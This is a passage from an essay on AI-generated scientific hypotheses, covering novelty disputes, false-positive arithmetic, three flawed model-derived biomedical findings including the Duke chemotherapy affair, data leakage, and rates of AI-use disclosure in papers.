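| Robin, first round | 30 treatments | 5 or 10 | Y-27632 increased phagocytosis | 20 or 25 |
| Robin, second round | At least 10 drugs | 10 | Ripasudil did best | Unclear |
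| GPT-4, breast cancer | 16 drug pairs | 16 | 3 beat the controls, then 3 of 4 new pairs scored above zero | 0 |

### The dispute over novelty

The phage result soon attracted an objection. In 2023, Penadés's own team had published a paper on how this family of islands spreads by taking phage tails, and they had given that paper to Co-Scientist along with the question. Much of the answer was therefore already in the material the system received, but the paper did not explain how the islands reach other species. At the time, the team believed that an island could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell.

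Co-Scientist may have found the answer by overlooking the limitation that had held the humans back. Penadés replied that the pieces had already been published, but separately, and that the system had put them together. Both explanations can be true. A system that ignores a supposed limitation will look brilliant if the limitation turns out to be wrong, but it will waste a laboratory's time if the limitation is real.

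There was a similar argument about Robin. Scientists had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration, and Ghareeb and colleagues found that Robin's literature search had included a paper showing that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in weak retinal cells from human donors. They say that Robin was the first to propose these drugs for the dry form on that basis. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White of FutureHouse said he was glad that people who called the idea obvious in retrospect found it believable, and that it would help patients in the end however obvious it was. The team accepted that this was not a "move 37", the move with which the program AlphaGo surprised experts in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

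White's answer sums up the testing view, and it is right about ripasudil. If the drug slows blindness, patients will not mind that the clue was in an old paper. But novelty still matters for judging the system. Finding an answer that is mostly in the supplied documents is a useful ability, and it is weak evidence of how well the system would do on a disease where nobody has published the relevant findings.

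Origin also affects what counts as a test. Suppose the agent proposed the diabetes tablet because of a 2019 data set on muscle cells, and the lead researcher then finds that the 2019 data support the tablet. She has learned almost nothing, because the hypothesis was built to fit them. The phage experiments avoided this problem only because they were unpublished and Co-Scientist had no access to them. A researcher may be unable to tell whether a language model trained on much of the internet was trained on a given data set, so collecting new data is safest.

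### How many positive results are true

Whether origin matters also depends on arithmetic that John Ioannidis made famous in a 2005 article, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and a laboratory tests them all. Its experiment has 80% power to detect a true effect and a 5% false-positive rate, so one false hypothesis in 20 passes by chance.

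Of the 20 true hypotheses, 16 pass. Of the 980 false ones, 49 pass. The laboratory now has 65 positive results, and only 16 of them, about a quarter, are true. In general, if *p* is the share of hypotheses that are true before testing:

share of positives that are true = (*p* × power) / (*p* × power + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

With these numbers, that is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%. If the laboratory repeats the test on the 65 hypotheses that passed, about 12.8 of the 16 true ones pass again, but only about 2.5 of the 49 false ones do, so about 84% of the remaining hypotheses are true. Each test a hypothesis passes multiplies the odds that it is true by 16, the power divided by the false-positive rate.

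The table compares this system with a better one, 10% of whose hypotheses are true.

| Independent tests passed | If 2% are true at the start | If 10% are true at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% |
| One | 25% | 64% |
| Two | 84% | 97% |
| Three | 99% | More than 99% |

After three independent tests, the system that produced a hypothesis hardly matters, as the fourth view predicts. It matters a great deal after one test, when the same result from the same experiment leaves one system's hypothesis probably false and the other's probably true. Several of the best-known AI-generated hypotheses in biomedicine are still near the top of this table, supported by only one or two kinds of cell experiment.

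The 84% also depends on the tests being independent, and often they are not. Suppose 20 of the 49 false positives came from a fault in the method, such as drugs that interfere with the dye marking dead cells. All 20 would pass a repeat with the same dye, along with one or two of the other 29, and only about 37% of the survivors would be true. A different method, ideally in another laboratory, is much more useful than a second run of the first one. The second test also discards about three of the 16 true hypotheses that passed the first.

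The lead researcher's result for the diabetes tablet therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing how the tablet was chosen and what else she tested. If she tried five useless drugs, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is about 23%, and with ten it is about 40%. So she should report every drug she tested, including the failures, and say where the list came from. She could keep this log herself, although Zitnik suggests that AI could maintain a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists decide which experiments to run.

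Ideally, the AI system would also supply the missing *p*, the probability that each hypothesis is true. Google DeepMind points out that scientists value AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures, partly because it gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. Reliable confidence estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning remain an unsolved problem. For now, the person choosing has to estimate *p* from the system's past results, which is difficult when published accounts emphasise the successes.

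### Who decides what is worth testing

Reichenbach's distinction does not clearly cover the decision to test a hypothesis. A scientist who spends a year on a hypothesis has gone beyond thinking of it but has not yet asserted it. The philosopher Larry Laudan called this stage the context of pursuit in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) and argued that it can be rational to pursue a theory one does not believe. The decision to pursue it still needs reasons, such as a good chance of success, a large benefit if it works or a cheap experiment.

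AI systems increasingly take part in this decision. In the 2026 preprint *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes execution-level tasks, in which people set the goal and a machine searches for a solution, from agenda-setting tasks, in which the machine helps decide which questions and hypotheses deserve attention. AlphaFold performs an execution-level task. Khosrowi places Co-Scientist among the systems that move towards agenda-setting, and Robin seems to go further, since it chose the mechanism and the experiment as well as the drugs.

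Khosrowi asks whether such systems can guide research successfully, and how anyone could tell. The evidence so far often concerns something else, such as how interesting scientists find a system's ideas. SciMuse, which Khosrowi describes, generated 4,400 research ideas, and 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society rated how interesting they were. Nearly a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5 out of 5, including 394 that scored 5. The developers then trained models to predict these ratings. An idea can easily be interesting but false, while another trial of an old diabetes drug might help thousands of patients even if the idea is dull.

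The published literature is also a poor guide to what is worth trying, because it leaves out ideas that scientists dropped when they lacked money or doubted that a journal would be interested. A system that learns to predict future papers will tend to recommend what scientists would have done anyway. Some researchers have instead built systems to suggest "alien" hypotheses that people would probably miss. Someone has to choose between these two aims, and for a rare disease that few groups study, the choice could determine whether anyone works on it.

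Khosrowi also worries that recommendations change what they predict, which philosophers call performativity. If many laboratories follow the same ranking, the favoured drugs will get the experiments and produce the discoveries, including some false ones. The ranking will then look accurate, but nobody will learn whether the neglected drugs would have done better. The test results alone cannot reveal this bias, because only the drugs the ranking favoured were tested. A laboratory could check for it by occasionally testing a few low-ranked candidates, though it would have to spend money on drugs it expects to fail.

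In an essay, Google DeepMind describes the wider problem as a validation bottleneck. Borrowing Popper's phrase "conjectures and refutations", it calls AI agents conjecture machines that make ideas easy to produce, while refutations "remain physical and institutional". The essay recommends that governments open public laboratories to more researchers and invest in automated ones, and mentions a $100 million US National Science Foundation programme to build a network of facilities. DeepMind has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and funds independent scientists to test hypotheses they develop with its agents.

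More laboratories would help, but running twice as many single tests on equally poor hypotheses would double the false positives along with the true ones. Some of the new capacity should go to repeating positive results, and makers could do more to improve the hypotheses before anyone tests them. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, says in the essay that one hallucinated claim on the tenth page of an output can invalidate all of it, and spotting such a claim may take a specialist. A company that sells hypotheses also has an interest in other people paying to check them. DeepMind's funding for independent tests answers part of that concern, although it would be more reassuring if the scientists chose the hypotheses without the company's involvement and published the failures.

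The case for considering a hypothesis's origin is strongest when a test involves patients. If companies ran a 100-person trial of each of the 65 hypotheses that passed one laboratory test, 4,900 people would take a drug that could not help them, and 1,600 would take one that could. Running a second, independent laboratory test first would reduce those numbers to about 250 and 1,280. Some of those people would suffer side effects, and some would miss the chance to join a better trial.

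A researcher who tests an agent's hypothesis on cells in a dish can rely on the experiment to show whether the agent was right, and loses some time and money if it was wrong. In a trial for muscle-wasting disease, patients bear the risk before anybody knows the answer. Whoever starts that trial needs a justification for choosing the drug as well as a sound plan for testing it. An ethics committee asks for that justification before the first patient enrols, and the agent's ranking would not be enough.

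## Flawed AI-derived findings and who answered for them

Critics have reconstructed three cases in which published AI-derived biomedical findings turned out to be wrong, tracing each from the original claim to its correction. A neural network assigned bacterial proteins functions they do not have. A machine-learning analysis detected microbes in tumours that contained almost none. In the 2000s, doctors at Duke University used a statistical model built on mislabelled data to choose patients' chemotherapy.

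Strictly speaking, only the protein functions are AI-generated hypotheses. In the two cancer cases, people had the general idea and a model supplied the specifics, such as which microbe marks which tumour or which drug suits which patient. These cases are still relevant because nobody could check the model's output by eye, and the lead researcher faces the same problem with the diabetes tablet.

### Enzyme functions in *E. coli*

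Biologists do not yet fully understand the functions of about 30% of the genes in *Escherichia coli*, one of the most studied organisms. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, tried to fill part of that gap with DeepECtransformer, a model that predicts an enzyme's EC number. This number is a four-part code for the reaction the enzyme speeds up. The code becomes more specific from left to right, so enzymes 1.1.1.1 and 1.1.1.37 do the same kind of chemistry on different substances.

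The model uses a protein's amino acid sequence to score each of 2,802 EC numbers and predicts those that pass a threshold. If none passes, the software looks for a similar protein with a known function and copies its EC number. Kim and colleagues collected about 22 million enzyme sequences, trained the model on 80% of them and kept 10% for the final test. In that test, 97% of the model's predictions were correct, and it found 95% of the right numbers.

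The researchers then gave the model 1,569 poorly understood *E. coli* proteins, and it predicted EC numbers for 464. They picked three at random from a shortlist, made the proteins and measured their activity in the test tube, and all three had the activity the model had predicted.

De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked 453 of the predictions one by one against protein databases and published experiments. More than half conflicted with the evidence.

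| Verdict on the prediction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but already known | 136 | 30% |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing label | 27 | 6% |
| Correct, and missing from the main protein database | 3 | 1% |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 42 | 9% |
| In conflict with the evidence | 245 | 54% |

Of the 121 predictions that exactly matched the main database, 87% were already in the version that had supplied the model's training data, so the model was repeating answers from its training data.

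Many of the errors would have looked odd to a biologist. The model labelled one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. It labelled 12 others as histidine kinases, a common family of signalling enzymes, although none of the 12 resembles that family and experiments had already shown that eight have other functions. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think that when a sequence gave the model little information, it defaulted to labels that were common in its training data.

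The 54% figure is probably a little high. The critics cite published evidence against the proposed function for 119 of the 245 rejected predictions, which is about a quarter of all the predictions. They rejected the other 126 because the model had given the same number to several proteins, and they say that most, but not all, of these repeats were errors.

The three laboratory tests also look weaker than they first did. One of the proteins, YciO, carried out the predicted reaction, and Kim and colleagues reported that it did so faster than the equivalent enzyme from another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*. But *E. coli* already has an enzyme for this reaction, TsaC, and de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues calculate that YciO is more than 10,000 times slower. They also cite experiments showing that YciO does not do TsaC's job in living cells, including one from the 2009 paper that first established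 what TsaC does. YciO probably evolved from a duplicate of the TsaC gene and retains a little of its original activity. The critics accept the prediction for one of the other two proteins and consider the other unproven.

The re-analysis appeared 20 months after the original paper, in a different journal, and de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues mention no correction or reply. It is hard to say who would have been responsible for replying. Kim and colleagues wrote that predictions need experiments and could serve as candidates for further review, but they also described the 464 as successful predictions and ran the model on 128 million more sequences from 70,600 genomes. The claim about mycothiol was one row in a long file, and no person ever put it forward as their own judgement.

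### Data leakage

The enzyme model's repeated answers are an example of data leakage, in which a model gets information during training or testing that it won't have in real use. Suppose a laboratory tests a model on 100 proteins, 40 of which were also in the training data. The model gets all 40 right because it has seen the answers, and it gets 12 of the other 60 right. The laboratory reports 52% accuracy, but the model will be right about 20% of the time on proteins that nobody has studied.

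Near-duplicates cause a milder form of the same problem. Kim and colleagues removed redundant sequences but split the rest at random, so the same enzyme from two related bacteria could end up in both the training and test sets. The 97% therefore mostly measures how well the model recognises relatives of enzymes it has seen. That is useful, but proteins of unknown function often lack well-studied relatives. According to de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues, several models of this kind do poorly on enzymes that were in none of their training sets.

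Leakage can also happen before training, during data cleaning. In a hypothetical study, a laboratory tests tumours from three patients with kidney cancer and three with lung cancer for a virus and finds none, so all six values are zero. An analyst then adjusts the values for differences between hospitals, using a program that also takes each patient's cancer type into account. A small fault in this step changes the kidney zeros to 0.1 and the lung zeros to 0.2. The rule "above 0.15 means lung cancer" now classifies all six patients correctly, although the laboratory found no virus.

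Testing the rule on two patients held out from the rest would not expose the fault, because the program adjusted their numbers along with everyone else's. The rule fails only for new patients whose cancer type is still unknown, who are the only patients who need it.

Faults like these were widespread in early AI models for COVID-19. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, searched for studies of models that diagnosed the disease or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 from the first nine months of 2020, kept 415 after a first screening and judged 62 good enough to review in full. None of the models in those 62 studies was fit for clinical use.

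Some public image collections contained parts of older collections under a new name, so a team could unknowingly train and test a model on the same patients. Many teams used X-rays of children aged one to five as their comparison group, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) likewise judged nearly all the models in their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which they kept updating, to be at high risk of bias and their reported accuracy to be probably too high.

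A team that downloads a popular dataset in good faith inherits its duplicates. Each team is then held responsible only for its own paper, and the person who assembled the dataset may never have been held responsible.

### Microbes in tumours

Some microbes cause cancer, such as human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach cancer. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020), published in *Nature*, reported that most major types of cancer carry their own mixture of microbes, and that traces of microbial DNA in a blood sample could show whether a person had cancer and which kind. It reported that most of its machine-learning models were between 95% and 100% accurate.

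The group, led by Rob Knight of the University of California San Diego, used existing data from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of DNA and RNA sequences from thousands of patients. Sequencing machines produce short fragments called reads, and the archive records which reads match the human genome. Poore and colleagues compared the reads that did not match with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes.

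Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, repeated this work on three cancer types and found two errors. The first was that human reads were matched to bacteria. Matching to the human genome is imperfect, so the leftover reads still included more than a million human ones per sample. Many of the bacterial genomes in the database were unfinished drafts that mistakenly contained stretches of human DNA. Poore and colleagues had not put the human genome into the database, so human reads could match only these contaminated bacterial genomes.

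When the critics used finished bacterial genomes and added the human one, the bacteria almost vanished. These are the average numbers of reads per sample in 156 bladder cancer samples:

| Bacterium | Poore and colleagues | Gihawi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

The models' high accuracy came from the second error, in normalisation, the step meant to remove differences between laboratories. As in the example of the six zeros, this error marked the data by cancer type. Wrong counts alone would not explain the accuracy, since stray human DNA does not obviously differ between a bladder tumour and a breast tumour.

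The most important microbe for recognising one cancer of the adrenal gland was *Hepandensovirus*, which Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, the senior critic, told Retraction Watch is "a shrimp virus". All 79 adrenal tumours of that type had a raw count of zero for the virus. After normalisation, 71 of them had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other 17,500 or so samples had a value that low. A model could therefore identify the cancer almost perfectly from the normalised values, even though the virus had not been detected in any of the tumours.

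Gihawi and colleagues then selected the microbes and samples for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing that could distinguish the cancers. They ran the original group's own code on the normalised values for those entries. The models recognised cancers with a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of the 32 were at least as accurate as the published ones. The critics could not say exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong, but their test shows that it could create the signal from entries where no microbes had been detected.

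Gihawi and colleagues posted their first version in July 2023, more than three years after the *Nature* paper. Knight's group defended its findings in a 2024 paper, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, and pointed to other laboratories that had reported similar results. *Nature* asked experts to examine both sides, and in June 2024 its editors retracted the original paper, saying the evidence no longer supported some of its conclusions, as Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024) reports. By then other papers had cited it 610 times, and it had been central to founding a start-up, Micronoma.

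All the authors agreed to the retraction, and the editors alleged no misconduct in their notice. The authors' agreement is close to what people who hold named authors responsible for everything would ask of them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, Knight called the retraction warranted but still said the main conclusions were true.

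Other groups had to answer for data they had not produced. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, a later recount, found many of the counts more than 1,000 times too high and reported that at least a dozen studies had downloaded and built on them. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin re-analysed the data they had used to predict patients' survival and response to drugs, could not reproduce their results, and withdrew their paper (*Retraction Note*). The review *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* dates that retraction to 2025. Another journal issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study of adrenal tumours while the researchers re-analysed their data.

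Some links between tumours and microbes have held up. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* found in 2026 that many widely reported links were statistically unreliable, but it also identified one bacterium, *Streptococcus anginosus*, that made oral cancer cells grow faster in the laboratory. False results can therefore lead people to pursue microbes that are not there and to doubt the evidence for the few that are.

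### The Duke chemotherapy predictors

Unlike the enzyme model and the microbe analysis, a flawed model at Duke University was used to choose patients' treatment. In late 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that the activity of a tumour's genes could show which chemotherapy would work. They used a standard panel of 60 cancer cell lines whose response to each drug is public. For each drug, they chose the most sensitive and most resistant lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between them, and fitted a model to those genes. A doctor could then measure the activity of the same genes in a patient's tumour to predict whether the drug would work.

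Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method, so they asked two statisticians there, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, to look into it. The two could not reproduce the results. They ended up working backwards from the published figures to guess what the Duke group must have done, a practice they call forensic bioinformatics. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, describe what they found:

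- **Swapped labels.** For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke group tested its model on samples from 122 leukaemia patients, of whom it counted 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The study that had produced the samples counted 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant. If someone had swapped the labels, an accurate model would recommend the drug to the patients it was least likely to help.
- **Duplicates.** Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct. One appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant.
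- **A shifted list.** The published gene list for cisplatin was off by one row. After the statisticians shifted it back, 41 of the 45 entries matched the software's output. The software had not produced the other four, and the gene chip in question could not even measure two of them.
- **The wrong picture.** A paper about the drug temozolomide contained the chart for cisplatin.

The Duke group had singled out four genes as a biological reason to believe its cisplatin test, but the model had never chosen them. They included DNA repair genes, which can help a tumour resist the drug. A reader who judged the model by whether its explanation made sense would have been falsely reassured.

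Baggerly and Coombes point out that doctors have some intuition for what a high value of a single marker should mean, but nobody has that intuition for a pattern of 50 genes. A swapped label in a simple blood test would look strange within days, whereas the errors in the Duke data remained after two published corrections.

Meanwhile, Duke had started three clinical trials in which the test results determined the patients' chemotherapy. *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), an Institute of Medicine expert committee's report on the affair, lists 127 patients enrolled by July 2010, 56 with breast cancer and 71 with lung cancer. All of them received standard drugs, which is partly why the university's ethics board considered the risk small. But a test with swapped labels could still have led to a patient receiving the less suitable of two treatments.

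The statisticians had written to the Duke group about their concerns from November 2006 to June 2007 and then published a letter in *Nature Medicine*. Potti and Nevins replied that their approach was "reproducible and robust". University leaders thought the dispute was about arcane methods, and the trials continued.

Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes had published their full analysis and the US National Cancer Institute had intervened. The university asked two outside statisticians for a review. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke a report of new errors, but the university did not pass it on because its leaders feared it would bias the reviewers. The reviewers complained that they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to repeat the work, but they judged the approach "viable and likely to succeed", and the trials resumed in early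 2010.

The trials ended only after the National Cancer Institute failed to reproduce the cisplatin results and demanded the raw data. Someone had changed the drug-sensitivity values in the file the institute had received. With the true values, the model's predictions were no longer linked to the drug's effect. *Nature Medicine* retracted the original paper in January 2011, a little over four years after publishing it.

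The misconduct finding took almost five more years. In the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), the Office of Research Integrity concluded that Potti had altered data to make the predictors look more accurate. He had reversed the recorded response of 24 of 133 patients in one manuscript, and the recorded cancer recurrence for 46 of 89 samples in a file for a colleague. In a grant application, he wrote that six of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only four had enrolled and none had responded. The finding lists nine retractions that resulted from Duke's investigation. Retraction Watch's *It’s official* (2015) also mentions settled lawsuits and reprimands from medical boards.

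Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. He agreed that if he returned to federally funded research within five years, he would work under supervision. Bloomberg Law's *Patients, Researchers Demand Further Prosecution in Duke Case* (2015) reports that patients and researchers thought this far too lenient and objected that the office had looked only at him. The Cancer Letter's *ORI’s Deal with Potti Doesn’t Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) similarly criticizes the agreement for not addressing the role of the university's leaders.

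The objection has some force, since the Institute of Medicine describes people who each relied on somebody else. The committee that checked the trials' scientific merit apparently relied on the journals' decision to publish. The genomics institute ran the trials outside the cancer centre's usual supervision, and some of those involved held patents on the tests or had a stake in companies set up to sell them. Duke later surveyed 162 co-authors of Potti's papers, and none had questioned a paper or asked for a retraction before the university contacted them.

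### False effects from generated data

In the enzyme, tumour and Duke cases, models drew bad conclusions from data that people had collected, even if they had mishandled it. Generative AI can also produce the data. *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026) reports the computational biologist Thomas Burger's analysis of ten uses of generative AI in biology. Burger distinguishes outputs that people will test in an experiment from outputs that they treat as evidence. An experiment will normally fail if it tests a useless drug that a model suggested, but measurements that a model invents to fill gaps become part of the experiment.

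Suppose the lead researcher treats six dishes of muscle cells with the diabetes drug and leaves six untreated. In the untreated dishes, 55% of the cells survive on average. Survival in three of the treated dishes is 50%, 55% and 60%, which also averages 55%, so the drug shows no effect. The images of the other three are blurred, so she uses an AI system to reconstruct them. The system has learned from published papers that treated cells usually do better, and it produces images in which 75% survive. This raises the treated average to 65%, and the drug now appears to work.

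Burger is mostly concerned about less visible changes, such as software that slightly amplifies a signal during one of many processing steps. A researcher would have trouble noticing this without a deep understanding of how the software works.

False AI-derived discoveries are so far mainly a predicted risk, and the documented faults are smaller. AlphaFold 3's developers reported in 2024 that it could generate "hallucinated structures" in protein regions with no fixed shape, although low confidence scores can alert users to them. Robin's analysis agent found a much larger effect for ripasudil than a human analysis did. Neither fault led to a false discovery in the literature, because the developers looked for the fault and disclosed it.

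Greenbaum (2026), in *Scientific slop*, fears a slower kind of damage, in which an AI system wrongly links a genetic variant to a disease, someone deposits the link in a shared database, and later systems learn from it as if it were fact. Greenbaum calls this a conceptual analysis, not an empirical study, but the first part of the process happened without generative AI in the tumour case. Human DNA had got into thousands of bacterial genomes in public databases through ordinary carelessness, and one group's reliance on them led to a paper in *Nature*, a company and a dozen further studies. A system that adds entries faster than people can check them would make such accidents more likely.

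### Who found the flaws

| | Bacterial enzymes | Microbes in tumours | Duke chemotherapy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Functions for 464 *E. coli* proteins | Microbial DNA tells cancers apart | Gene activity shows which drug will work |
| Main flaws | Answers already in the training data, common labels repeated | Human DNA counted as bacterial, cancer type leaked during normalisation | Swapped labels, duplicated samples, altered data |
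| Who found them | Protein specialists at other universities | Genome and cancer researchers at other universities | Statisticians at another cancer centre |
| Time to first published re-analysis | 20 months | 3 years 4 months | About 1 year |
| What happened to the paper | No correction reported | Retraction after 4 years 3 months | Retraction after just over 4 years |
| Who answered | No reply reported | All the authors, by agreeing to the retraction | One researcher, in a federal settlement |

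Outsiders found the flaws in all three cases, after the authors and the journals' reviewers had missed them. Outsiders also wrote the COVID-19 reviews. These examples don't show that outsiders find most errors in AI-derived claims, because known cases are not a random sample. There is usually no public record when authors catch a mistake before submission or a reviewer stops a bad paper, and there is none when nobody re-checks a claim. The claims in these cases attracted scrutiny because they were prominent or other scientists wanted to use them. The COVID-19 reviews are better evidence of how common bad models can be, since the reviewers searched for every study on the subject, but they cover one disease in an emergency.

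The outsiders had unusual expertise. Salzberg's group had developed Kraken, the matching software that Poore and colleagues used, and de Crécy-Lagard's team studies the protein family that includes YciO. The cancer sequences, the cell-line data and the list of enzyme predictions were also available to people outside the original teams. The Duke group had documented its work so badly that its critics had to reconstruct it at length, whereas Gihawi and colleagues could run the original code on the original counts. An outsider could not do the same with a commercial AI agent whose training data and session records are private.

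### What the cases mean for the four positions

The tumour paper is the most encouraging case for the view that named authors answer for everything, and Duke is the least. Knight's group corrected the record together, but only after defending the result for most of a year. At Duke, signing the paper does not seem to have made any co-author check the work more closely. Authors can promise to investigate questions about their work, but the promise has no effect until somebody asks one, and the people best placed to ask may have careers that depend on the answer.

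The Duke errors also show the weakness of dividing responsibility. Many occurred in handoffs between specialists, when data from one laboratory was entered into another's software with the labels reversed or a row out of place. Several statisticians had worked on the tests, but the Institute of Medicine found a lack of continuity among them. It recommended that such projects include senior biostatisticians who share ownership of the work and are independent of its leader. In effect, this makes a named person responsible for the step from raw data to model. The tumour study needed somebody in a similar role to question the finding of a shrimp virus in a human adrenal gland.

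In all three cases, the people who built the model also wrote the paper, so the cases offer little evidence about how a company and its customers should share the blame. They suggest that access to the training data is not enough to prevent such errors. Kim and colleagues could have compared their predictions with the database that had supplied the training data and seen that many of the matches were already known. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues later examined which amino acids had influenced each prediction, and found that a few positions stood out in the correct predictions but almost none did in the wrong ones. A maker that ran this check before release could have flagged many of the doubtful labels, but a user without access to the model could not have run it.

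The view that only testing matters is the hardest to defend in these cases, because each claim had passed tests before it failed. The enzyme model did well on millions of sequences and in three laboratory experiments, the microbe models were nearly perfect on held-out samples, and the Duke group reported success on several sets of patients. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that these were bad tests and that better ones eventually settled the question. But critics often knew where to look because of how the claims had arisen. They asked which microbes the model relied on, or whether a label had come from the training data, which someone who cared only about test scores would have had no reason to ask.

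Explanations can also mislead, as the stray DNA-repair genes at Duke did. In all three cases, a test that did not share data or processing with the model would have helped. For YciO, that meant checking whether living cells could use it in place of TsaC, and for cisplatin, trying the predictor on lung tumours. The Duke group had reported testing the predictor only on ovarian cancer cells and ovarian tumours before using it to choose treatment for people with advanced lung cancer.

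## Whether peer review and disclosure catch bad AI-derived claims

Journals mainly rely on reviewers to catch bad AI-derived claims before publication, and on authors to disclose how they used AI, which tells reviewers where to look. The enzyme and tumour papers described their models openly, since the models were the point of the work, but reviewers still missed the errors. Reviewers have even less information if an AI agent supplied the idea and the paper barely mentions the agent.

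### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer of the paper on the diabetes tablet would read a page of reasoning with forty references, a methods section and a chart of muscle cell survival. She would probably not see the prompt or the agent's ranked list, and she would not know how many times the laboratory ran the agent before getting a list they liked. She would also not learn about other drugs the laboratory tried without success unless the paper mentioned them. A paper on the one drug that worked out of ten could therefore look identical to a paper on the only drug the laboratory tested.

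A reviewer can ask how an AI agent chose a hypothesis, but nothing in the paper prompts her to. Reviewers also miss many errors that are on the page. Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent *BMJ* reviewers papers into which they had inserted nine major errors. On average, the reviewers found fewer than three of the nine in the first paper, and a short training course helped only slightly. An error in how an agent chose the hypothesis is harder to find because it happened before anyone wrote the paper.

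Reviewers rarely repeat an analysis. Other researchers found the errors in the retracted tumour-microbiome paper only when they re-ran its analysis, which is far more than journals ask of unpaid reviewers.

### How often authors disclose AI use

The best-known figures come from He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), which examined the policies of 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields in a standard ranking. In January 2025, about 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of those, 3,556 journals, allowed it with disclosure, and 27 banned it. By October, almost 800 more journals required disclosure.

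He and Bu then looked for disclosures in the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Software searched for the names of AI tools and phrases about using them, and a language model judged whether each passage disclosed AI help with writing. They found such disclosures in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of that period to 0.43% two years later.

He and Bu deliberately excluded passages about using AI in the research itself. If the lead researcher had written in her methods section that an agent proposed the diabetes tablet, they would not have counted that as a disclosure. Their 0.1% figure therefore shows how rarely authors disclose AI help with writing, not how often they report that AI proposed a hypothesis.

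He and Bu also estimated how much AI-written text the abstracts contained. Language models favour certain adjectives, so the researchers found the mixture of human and AI writing that best explained the adjectives in a large group of abstracts. The AI share grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy. In early 2025 it was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies a share of roughly 17%. The method works only for groups of papers, so it cannot show whether any single author used AI. It also cannot distinguish a sentence that AI corrected from one that AI invented.

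He and Bu caution that some policies may have been too new to have had any effect on published papers.

### How much biomedical writing shows signs of AI

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) give a much higher estimate in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They studied 1.19 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, a US government archive of biomedical articles, and counted 379 words that became more common after ChatGPT appeared. These words, such as "delves" and "potential", can occur in a paper on any subject.

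For each word, they used the years 2018 to 2022 to predict how many papers would contain it if language models did not exist. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against a prediction of 33%. The gap of 17 points understates AI use, because some of the authors who used AI would have written "these" anyway. If *q* is the observed share and *p* the predicted one, then:

share of papers with AI help ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

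For "these", that is 0.17 / 0.67, or at least 25%. The formula gives only a minimum because not every AI-edited abstract contains the word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore replaced the single word with a large set of words and counted papers that contained at least one of them. With a well-chosen set, nearly every AI-edited paper contains one, and the minimum comes close to the true share. On simulated papers, their estimates were always within two percentage points of the true share.

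By this method, 89% of full papers from December 2025 showed signs of AI help, as did 68% of abstracts. The share was lower in methods sections than in discussions. It was also much lower in countries where most people speak English. In 2025, it was 28% for papers from the UK and 85% for papers from South Korea. So much of the help is probably translation and polishing, which has little to do with where a hypothesis came from.

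The estimate assumes that people would have kept writing as they did before 2023. Some authors may have picked up words that AI models use often, and others now avoid them.

### Why the two figures cannot be subtracted

The gap between 89% and 0.1% does not show that nearly nine in ten biomedical authors hide their use of AI, because the two figures describe different papers at different times and count different things. The table adds a third study, which I discuss below.

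| Study | Papers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
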